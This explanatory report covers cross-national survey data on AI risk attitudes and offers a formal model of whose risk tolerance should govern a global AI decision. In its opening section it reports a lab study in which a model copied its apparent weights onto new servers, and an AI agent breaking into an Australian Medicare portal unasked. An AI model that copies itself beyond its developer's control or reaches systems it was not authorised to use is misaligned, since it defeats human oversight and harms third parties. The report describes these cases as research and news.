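# Cross-national differences in AI risk attitudes and whose tolerance should govern

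## What risk attitudes are and why AI risk crosses borders

Attitudes to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) differ between countries, with most residents worried about the technology in some and looking forward to it in others. On many matters, such as face recognition by the police or chatbots in schools, countries do not need to settle the difference because each can write its own rules and live with the results. A worldwide catastrophe caused by AI would affect people regardless of their own country's rules. Surveys can show how far populations disagree about such a risk, but it is a question for political philosophy and governments whose view should count when one decision exposes all of them.

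*Catastrophic AI risk* means the chance that AI causes harm on a global scale, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems running outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might also cede control passively, without any system working against them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference led by three people who work in Beijing and Cambridge, similarly describes harms that are widespread, hard to reverse and a possible threat to humanity's long-term survival.

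Lawmakers and emergency planners often use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage as an AI catastrophe, in line with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and with California's Senate Bill 53. An accident of that size could stay within one country, and that country could decide for itself how much to spend on preventing it.

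### How a few companies can expose everyone

Building the most capable AI systems takes vast numbers of specialised chips, and few organisations own them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

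Most notable AI models come from the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from four other places. Companies produced more than 90% of them, led by OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The list is hand-picked and not exhaustive, but only a very large error would change the two countries' lead.

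Harm that starts at one of these companies can spread to other countries in more than one way. Software can run on servers anywhere, so a system that escaped its developer's control could copy itself onto machines abroad. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A model could also help someone make a biological weapon and start an epidemic that crosses borders. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

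Australia experienced a small and fairly harmless case of cross-border AI risk in 2026. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) dates the breach to June, while *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026) dates it to 18 July. Nobody had asked the agent to break in. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach before then. The Australian government had not built the agent and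 had no say over its safeguards.

A country that banned AI within its borders would give up the benefits but remain almost as exposed to a catastrophe that began elsewhere. Even the leading country cannot remove the risk alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that if the United States halted development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both halted, a third party would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. These figures are rough, and the paper uses them to support a worldwide ban. But the argument does not depend on the exact figures, because while several countries have capable developers, one country's caution leaves much of the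 risk in place. A few places have leverage that most countries lack. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

The benefits of AI spread differently from its dangers. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through a programming interface, and a company can sell that access in one country and withhold it in another. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. A person can therefore be fully exposed to the dangers of AI while getting almost none of its benefits.

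Governments have begun to argue about this in public. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the rival American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council that AI could endanger all of humanity and asked countries to set safeguards (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). The British foreign secretary agreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or build new global institutions to constrain it, and offered allies a share in the benefits.

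### Perceived risk, tolerance and trust

Some of that disagreement may concern facts and some of it values, and a survey question about worry can easily mix the two. *Perceived risk* is how likely and how bad a person believes a harm to be. Even specialists disagree widely about it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though it recommends continued monitoring as systems grow more autonomous. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to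 do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. Those are disagreements about fact, and evidence could in principle narrow them.

*Risk tolerance* is the highest probability of a given harm that a person or population would accept for a given benefit. It can't be inferred from how likely they think the harm is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and they then call a chance of that size unacceptable. A reader with a higher tolerance could accept the same estimate and consider the risk acceptable. In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. A hopeful answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean a low estimate of danger. It doesn't establish the researchers'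 tolerance either, since someone can believe a gamble has good odds without agreeing to take it.

*Trust* is the willingness to rely on a company, government or other body to handle AI well. Its effect often comes through perceived risk. Suppose a woman believes that careless handling of a powerful system has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that careful handling has none. If she puts the chance of carelessness at 5%, her perceived risk is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. After a scandal she raises the chance of carelessness to 50%, and her perceived risk becomes 10%, although she has learned nothing new about the technology. Part of Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about the Medicare breach likewise concerned OpenAI's conduct. He objected to how long the company had taken to tell his government and how it did so, AsiaOne reported.

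People may tell a pollster that they are not worried about AI for different reasons. An engineer may think talk of catastrophe is science fiction. A nurse in a town without a doctor may put the chance of disaster at several per cent but think the risk worth taking because she expects AI to bring her patients diagnoses they cannot get now. A retired official may think the technology very dangerous in the wrong hands but be confident that the regulator will keep it out of them. Someone else may give the same answer without ever having thought about the matter.

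Different events would change each person's answer. Solid evidence that AI systems resist shutdown would alarm the engineer, while the nurse had already allowed for something like it. The official would no longer be calm after learning that the regulator had hidden an accident. If the diagnoses never arrived, the nurse would have a reason to change her answer, but the other two would not. *Risk attitude* is the general term for a person's worry, perceived risk and risk tolerance, and researchers cannot separate these with a single question about worry.

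### The acceptance threshold

A little algebra pulls belief and tolerance apart. Let a project bring a person a benefit *b* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, and let *p* be the probability of catastrophe. The benefit arrives only if the catastrophe does not, so its probability is 1 − *p*. The expected gain is then (1 − *p*)*b* and the expected loss is *pL*. A person who compares the two accepts the project when

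(1 − *p*)*b* − *pL* ≥ 0.

Multiplying out gives *b* − *pb* − *pL* ≥ 0, which is the same as *b* ≥ *p*(*b* + *L*). Dividing both sides by *b* + *L* leaves

*p* ≤ *b*/(*b* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the *acceptance threshold*, the probability of catastrophe at which expected gain equals expected loss. It depends only on the size of the benefit relative to the loss, not on the person's belief about *p*. Somebody who stands to gain one ninth of what they stand to lose has a threshold of 10%. For anyone who expects a larger gain relative to the loss, the 10% chance that Scher and colleagues reject is acceptable under the formula. When the benefit is small compared with the loss, the threshold is close to *b*/*L*, so doubling the benefit nearly doubles the threshold.

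All this assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory prescribes. Many people do not, and some would say nobody should when human survival is at stake. A person who refuses every such gamble, whatever the benefit, has a risk tolerance of zero even if the formula assigns them a threshold of 20%. The formula also treats the loss as known, but it is unclear whether *L* should cover only the people now alive or also everyone who might have lived after them. If *L* grows tenfold, the threshold shrinks nearly tenfold. Benefit and loss must also fit on one scale, so that a person can compare a higher wage or a cured disease with the death of everyone they know.

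There is a less visible assumption about what happens after a refusal. The formula supposes that a person who says no gains nothing and risks nothing. If other developers carry on regardless, refusal still leaves some probability *q* of catastrophe, and its expected result is −*qL* instead of zero. The condition for going ahead becomes

(1 − *p*)*b* ≥ (*p* − *q*)*L*.

When refusal does not lower the risk at all, *q* equals *p*, the right-hand side is zero, and any benefit, however small, is a reason to proceed. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in the race, which he believes would happen even without him. So a company or country that decides alone may go ahead with a project that it would prefer everyone, itself included, to give up. The simple threshold *b*/(*b* + *L*) applies to a joint decision that permits or stops all developers at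 once.

### Three countries and one decision

In a hypothetical case, three countries must decide together whether to allow one advanced AI system. In a catastrophe, each person would lose 100 units, which represents everything they have to lose. Country A is rich, and its people, who already live comfortably, expect modest gains. Country B is an emerging economy whose people expect large gains. Country C is poor and has little access to AI.

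| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 billion |
| Benefit per person (*b*) | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Loss per person (*L*) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Believed probability of catastrophe (*p*) | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Acceptance threshold | 5/105 = 4.8% | 25/125 = 20% | 1/101 = 1.0% |
| Expected result per person, on its own belief | −5.5 | +22.5 | −1.0 |
| Decision | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

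These numbers are hypothetical. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones, which is consistent with the gap between A and C. B's large benefit assumes that an improvement is worth more to people who start with less. The example also simplifies by treating all residents of a country as if they thought alike.

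Countries A and C both refuse, but different changes would lead them to accept. A refuses because its people believe the risk is above their threshold of 4.8%, so they would accept if they came to share B's estimate of 2%. C already holds that estimate but refuses because its benefit is too small to justify a risk above 1%. Further safety research might persuade C if it brought the perceived risk below 1%. Otherwise, C would need a benefit of a little over 2 units. Benefit sharing could provide this by giving countries without leading developers access to AI, its revenue or the means to use it.

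B and C hold the same belief about the danger but decide differently. B would say yes even at A's estimate of 10%. Its decision is more sensitive to the size of the loss, and it would refuse if its people came to value the loss at more than 1,225 units, perhaps because they began to count future generations. A survey of perceived risk would group B with C, while a survey that asked whether to go ahead would group A with C.

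If each country could set its own level of risk, B would build the system, A and C would not, and there would be little to argue about. But if anyone builds it, all five billion people face the same chance of catastrophe. One decision therefore sets the risk for everyone, and the question is whose threshold should govern it. C's threshold rules out the project on either estimate of the danger, B's allows it on both, and A's allows it only on the lower one.

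## How worry and optimism about AI differ between countries

In September 2026, two American polling organisations published surveys of public feeling about AI within a week of each other. Their results differed, largely because they asked different questions. Pew Research Center found that more people were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned in only one of 37 countries. Gallup found that more people had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries it covered. Both found high levels of worry in rich Western countries, particularly the United States.

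### Concern and excitement in Pew's surveys

Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 37% were more concerned and 41% felt both equally. Excitement led only in Israel, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

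The median of 37% is the figure for the middle country when all 37 are ranked by the share of people who are mainly concerned. It isn't the share of the world's population that is mainly concerned, because India and Israel count equally despite their different population sizes. Lippert (2026) reported for Pew, in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries.

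A year earlier, Pew had asked the same question in 25 countries, where a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). About half of adults gave that answer in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% did in South Korea. Pew interviewed people by telephone in most of the rich countries and face to face in the middle-income ones, while Americans answered online. People may answer an interviewer differently from a screen, so gaps of a few points between countries mean little, but a gap of more than 30 points probably reflects a real difference in attitudes.

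The rise in the median from 34% to 37% is weak evidence that opinions changed, because the two surveys covered different sets of countries, which can shift the median by itself. Changes within a single country are more informative. In the United States, the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Most of that rise came before 2025, when the share was already about 50%. Other countries have shorter survey records, and Lippert reports growing concern in only some places.

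### Feelings about AI in Gallup's survey

Gallup is measuring attitudes to AI in more than 140 countries, in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) gives the first results, for 37 countries. Gallup asked about use and attitudes only if people had heard of AI tools. Those people answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI made them feel emotions such as happiness, sadness and worry.

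Among people who knew of AI, 72% in the median country reported at least one positive emotion about it and 41% at least one negative emotion, according to *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on a Gallup survey. Curiosity was the most common emotion, and worry was the most common negative one. Negative emotions outnumbered positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

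The United States had the highest share of worried people, at 74% of those who knew of AI. The Netherlands followed with 67%, Canada with 64%, the United Kingdom with 63%, New Zealand with 61%, Ireland with 60% and Malta with 57%. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in rich Western countries also use AI more. On average, 29% of people in these seven countries used it daily, compared with 17% in the other 30. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Diego-Rosell as saying that this worry "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", but he had not yet seen results for Germany or France.

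Worry was high in these seven countries, but positive feelings were still more common in six of them. In the Netherlands, 67% of people who knew of AI felt worried, so more than 67% must have reported a positive emotion. The two shares add up to more than 134%, so at least 34% must have felt both worry and a positive emotion.

Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that in 25 countries most people who knew of AI told Gallup it would improve their daily lives, but a majority expected it to be good for their country in only 18. In at least seven countries, most of this group therefore expected AI to benefit them personally but did not expect it to be good for their country. Antipov reports that only 36% of Americans who knew of AI thought it would mostly benefit their country.

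### Why Pew and Gallup seem to disagree

A translator who enjoys working with a chatbot but fears that it will halve her income may tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited, and the results then won't record her enjoyment. In Gallup's survey, she can report both a pleasant emotion and worry, and Gallup counts her under both. A country full of people who answered this way would look concerned in Pew's survey and evenly divided in Gallup's.

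Gallup chose its format after trying a question closer to Pew's. In late 2025 its interviewers asked 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that many refused to choose. One Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Others wanted to separate their own prospects from other people's, or the present from the future.

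But the format cannot explain the whole difference. In Pew's survey, roughly 78% of people in a typical country were either more concerned than excited or equally both (37% plus 41%, although medians cannot strictly be added). If all of them had reported a negative emotion to Gallup, its median for negative feelings would be far above 41%. The wording may be part of the reason, since someone can be concerned about AI, as they might be about traffic, without feeling worried or sad. Some people who chose Pew's middle answer may also have no strong feelings. Gallup's most common positive emotion was curiosity, and people can be curious about something they dislike or fear.

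The surveys also differ in whom their percentages describe. According to Antipov, only 12% of adults in Malawi had heard of AI tools, compared with 96% in Singapore. If 72% of the people who knew of AI felt positive in each country, that would be 69% of all adults in Singapore but under 9% in Malawi, where most adults would have no recorded feeling about AI. Pew found that people who had heard more about AI were more likely to expect job losses. If feelings about AI follow the same pattern, leaving out people who had not heard of it would have made Gallup's results slightly more negative.

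Both organisations reported on 37 countries, but not the same 37. Pew's list included France, for which Gallup had no results yet, and Gallup's included Malta and Malawi. The medians therefore describe different groups of countries, so it is safer to compare countries that appear in both. Attitudes in the United States were negative in both surveys. Israel was the only country where excitement led in Pew's survey, and positive feelings led there in Gallup's. Positive feelings also led in Nigeria in Gallup's survey, and Nigerians in Pew's were about as likely to expect new jobs as lost ones. In these three countries at least, the choice of question affects the level of worry but not the general picture.

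The effect of question wording is easier to check in American polls, because several organisations survey the same population. Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. When pollsters offered a middle answer, many people chose it (37% in Pew's survey) and few gave a positive one (9% in both Pew's survey and a separate American survey by Gallup). By contrast, in Gallup's international survey, 36% of Americans who knew of AI said it would mostly benefit their country. The way a question is asked can therefore change the positive share considerably, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys Roser compared.

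### Excitement and nervousness in the Ipsos survey

Ipsos, a French polling company, asks about excitement and nervousness separately, as Gallup does with its emotions. Its questions concern "products and services using AI". Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the summary of its fifth annual survey, covers 32 countries and puts the two feelings almost level worldwide, with many people reporting both. An average of 50% said that such products made them nervous. Regional averages from Ipsos (2026) differ far more:

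| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

Excitement varies by 35 points between these regions and nervousness by only 18. People in Asia-Pacific countries are slightly more nervous than Europeans on average, but many more of them are also excited. Measuring only nervousness would miss most of the difference between the two regions. In terms of the acceptance threshold, excitement is more likely to reflect the benefit people expect than the danger they perceive, although Ipsos did not ask about either in those terms.

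Britain looks more like North America than like the rest of Europe. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of people in Britain were nervous about AI and 29% were excited. Regional averages can also hide differences within Asia-Pacific, which includes New Zealand, the fifth most worried country in Gallup's survey. Ipsos interviews people online, and in many middle-income countries its respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the general population, so its high figures for excitement in Asia and Latin America may partly reflect the views of the people there who stand to gain most from AI.

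Ipsos surveys found that attitudes toward AI changed suddenly between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have not shifted much since. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while 52% said in 2025 that the products made them nervous. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years.

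### Rich and poor countries, and the exceptions

The polling company Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in June 2026. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI, and people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most optimistic, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The other surveys suggest a similar pattern, with people in rich English-speaking countries more worried and people in several large middle-income countries more hopeful.

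Worry about AI also differs by language within the rich West. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that 33–36% of Americans, Australians, Britons and Canadians were worried about what AI would do to their future careers, compared with 21–28% in the Western European countries surveyed. But the Dutch were the second most worried people in Gallup's survey, and Pew's 2025 survey found Italians as concerned as Americans.

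Wealth doesn't fully predict a country's attitudes to AI either, as the comparison of individual countries below shows. The Pew figures are from 2026 unless marked, and a dash means a figure is missing.

| Country | Pew | Gallup, 2026 | Ipsos or Public First, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited | 74% worried; negative feelings lead | Among the most pessimistic (Public First) |
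| Canada | – | 64% worried; positive feelings lead | Among the most pessimistic (Public First) |
| United Kingdom | – | 63% worried; positive feelings lead | 62% nervous, 29% excited (Ipsos, Britain) |
| Israel | More excited than concerned | Positive feelings lead | – |
| South Korea | 16% more concerned (2025) | – | – |
| Brazil | About half more concerned (2025) | – | Among the most optimistic (Public First) |
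| Nigeria | 26% expect fewer jobs, 27% more | Positive feelings lead | Among the most optimistic (Public First) |

South Korea and Israel are rich, yet few South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, and Israelis were more often excited than concerned. Stanford HAI counts Singapore, which is richer than most of the West, among the places most optimistic about AI, along with China, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. By contrast, negative feelings about AI were more common than any other kind in Egypt and Palestine, which are far poorer than any of Gallup's seven worried Western countries. The Philippines had the highest concern in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), a 29-country study of AI at work, driverless cars and robotic surgery.

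Brazilians were among the most concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey and among the most optimistic in Public First's 2026 survey. Opinion could have changed in a year, or the two organisations could have reached different kinds of Brazilians. People can also expect a great deal of good from AI and still be more concerned than excited about it. Someone could cite a respectable poll to call Brazil either hopeful or fearful, which is a reason to distrust any ranking based on a single question.

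### Fears about jobs

The broadest agreement in any of these surveys is about jobs. In 34 of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, more people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in their country over the next 20 years than expected it to lead to more. TechSpot reports that in the median country, 46% expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more, 13% expected little difference and 25% were unsure. South Koreans and Australians were the most likely to expect fewer jobs, at 76%, followed by Americans at 71%.

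Uncertainty accounts for part of the gap between rich and poor countries in how many people expect AI to reduce jobs. In Thailand and the Philippines, people who were unsure outnumbered those who expected fewer jobs. Within many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because fewer of them were unsure. A low share of worried people in a poorer country can therefore reflect uncertainty as well as optimism. Nigeria was unusual in that about as many people expected more jobs (27%) as fewer (26%).

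People's expectations about AI and jobs can differ sharply from how concerned they are about AI overall. In 2026, South Korea tied for the most pessimistic forecast about jobs, a year after it had the smallest share of mainly concerned people among the 25 countries Pew surveyed. Opinion may have changed in between, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Many South Koreans may expect AI to eliminate jobs but still think that they or their country will be better off.

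People also worry less about their own jobs than about other people's. In the Western countries where YouGov asked, only 6–14% of people expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, yet 67–80% of those in work said they were not worried about their current job. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that American workers were less likely than people worldwide to think AI would replace them, although many Americans expected harm to the job market. A British participant in Gallup's trial interviews said they were less worried for themselves than for people early in their careers.

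In the United States, expectations about AI and jobs have worsened most among young people. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026, while the share among those aged 65 and over rose from 58% to 63%. Adults under 35 were also more worried about jobs than older adults in countries including Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia, according to The News International. Pew had previously asked the question only in the United States, so its data can't show whether young people elsewhere have also become more pessimistic.

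### What the questions were about

Most questions in these surveys are about jobs, products and daily life, not catastrophe. Pew's main question mentions daily life, and Ipsos asks about products and services. Gallup defined AI through familiar tools and uses, such as writing text or making images, because an abstract definition had confused people in trial interviews. This made the answers easier to compare between countries, but it also directed people's attention to the chatbots they knew rather than to systems that companies might build later.

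Some people did have larger dangers in mind. One South African in Lau and Nugroho's trial interviews was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but uneasy about jobs and afraid that AI would kill people. Public First's respondents often mentioned AI taking control. Someone who answered yes to "worried" on Gallup's questionnaire could have had any of these fears, and the questionnaire has no follow-up question to distinguish fear of losing a job from fear of human extinction. In these items, Pew, Gallup and Ipsos also didn't ask people how likely they thought a catastrophe was, or what chance of one they would accept in return for the benefits they expected.

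## What is known about tolerance for an AI catastrophe

Some pollsters ask about AI catastrophe, but hardly any ask what chance of it people would accept in return for a given benefit. Many ask how likely people think it is that AI will wipe out humanity or escape human control. Others ask about policy, such as whether governments should slow, pause or ban AI development. Readers can easily mistake answers about likelihood or policy for answers about tolerance.

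### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Public First's 15-country poll is the broadest survey to touch on the subject. According to GZERO Media, just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control was among the most common fears, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". GZERO Media doesn't report what percentage had this fear or how likely they thought a takeover was, and people can fear an event they consider very improbable.

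Polls that ask people for a number get answers that are hard to summarise. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that among all American adults the mean answer would be 26%, the median 15% and the most common about 1%, with 13% of people choosing exactly zero. The poll took place six months after ChatGPT's release and is a poor guide to what Americans think now, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of summary. If every American would accept a risk of up to 10%, someone who gave the median answer would reject the project and someone who gave the most common answer would accept it.

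Wording matters at least as much. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked for answers in words instead of numbers, and an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction "not at all likely". In a YouGov poll from the same year, 44% of Americans called it very or somewhat likely. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), a study of Chinese students for the Jamestown Foundation, points out that Rethink Priorities asked about extinction within a set period, such as 10 or 50 years, which may explain part of the gap.

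More recent American polls suggest widespread fear, again without probabilities. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two weeks later, International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) described a poll with a higher figure. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand might still agree that AI "could" threaten human survival.

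Far fewer people name AI when a pollster asks an open question about extinction. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,500 adults in Great Britain to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory has put a similar question to small samples of about 300 Americans. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in its latest survey. An open question avoids suggesting AI to respondents, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is, since two people who both name AI might put the chance at 0.01% and 10%.

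Rankings have the same limitation. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. The students ranked misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, while 64% disagreed. American adults had also ranked AI last in a Rethink Priorities survey a year earlier, so the ranking does not set the Chinese students apart. When asked which risks from AI concerned them most, the students still chose existential risk first more often than any other except surveillance and loss of privacy.

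Australians ranked AI third in 2024, after nuclear war and climate change, according to *Australians are concerned about AI risks*. About one in three thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

People can think a catastrophe unlikely and still be seriously concerned about it, because they also consider how bad the harm would be. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and the impact of 18 risks separately. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than economic or ethical ones but far more damaging. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down.

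### What people want governments to do

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI policy far more often than people in other countries. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, released a poll of 2,000 American adults. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) classed 64% of them as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. That figure combines the 30% of respondents who thought nobody should ever develop it with the roughly 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes the whole 64% as wanting scientific agreement on safety first, which understates how firmly the 30% objected.

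Bryson Gillette also asked about reasons for and against building superhuman AI. Of the respondents, 58% said an end to disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it, and 66% said the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. The 23% who called extinction a bad reason not to build it perhaps thought it too unlikely to matter, thought the risk worth taking, or misread a confusing scale. Respondents rated each reason separately, so their answers do not show how much risk of extinction they would accept for a given amount of progress against disease.

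Americans have remained wary since then. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. But in an October 2026 study by Bryson Gillette, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

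Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, who chose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could therefore cite the survey as evidence that most voters want a ban or that most oppose one. In a separate question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. Some of these voters must have rejected the ban in favor of safety standards, although the ban and the condition they endorsed would both stop a developer who could not prove its system safe.

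Outside the United States, polls on pausing AI come mostly from other rich Western countries. In a September 2026 poll, about half of respondents in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States favoured pausing work on more powerful systems, according to a Ukrainian news report (Молотов, 2026, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*). In a January 2026 survey for Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), almost two-thirds of respondents in Australia thought AI was moving too fast.

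The few figures from China show less support for a pause than American polls do. Among the students whom Corvino and Li surveyed, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 43% opposed it. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% supported a pause. An earlier Chinese poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, found that 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% supported a pause on all research into large models. But 91% of its respondents wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large models used in social services, so many who did not support a pause still wanted regulation. Both Chinese results are at least two years old, and students at two elite universities do not represent China. There appear to be no comparable polls from Africa, Latin America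 or India.

### Why support for a pause does not reveal a threshold

At best, a person's answer about stopping AI shows whether their estimate of *p* is above or below their acceptance threshold, *b*/(*b* + *L*), but not what either number is. An American who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and a Chinese student who puts it at 0.1% would disagree about a ban even if both had a threshold of 1%.

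A pause reveals even less than a permanent ban would, because people can want to reduce a risk that they would accept if they had to. Suppose a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *p*′, and the delay reduces the benefit by *d*. Going ahead now has an expected result of (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*. Pausing first has an expected result of (1 − *p*′)(*b* − *d*) − *p*′*L*. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the pause is better when

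(*p* − *p*′)(*b* + *L*) > (1 − *p*′)*d*.

A resident of the hypothetical Country B would gain 25 units from AI and lose 100 in a catastrophe, so her threshold is 20%. She would accept a 5% risk, which gives her an expected gain of 18.75 units. But if a pause would cut the risk to 0.5% and reduce her gain from AI by 2 units, her expected gain would rise to about 22.4, so she would tell a pollster that she supports the pause. She would support it even if it reduced her gain by up to about 5.7 units, more than a fifth of the total.

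Someone with a low tolerance for risk can also oppose a pause. Suppose a resident of Country C has a threshold of only 1% and believes the risk is 10%, but expects developers to ignore a pause. He opposes it as pointless, although he would tolerate far less risk than the woman who supports it.

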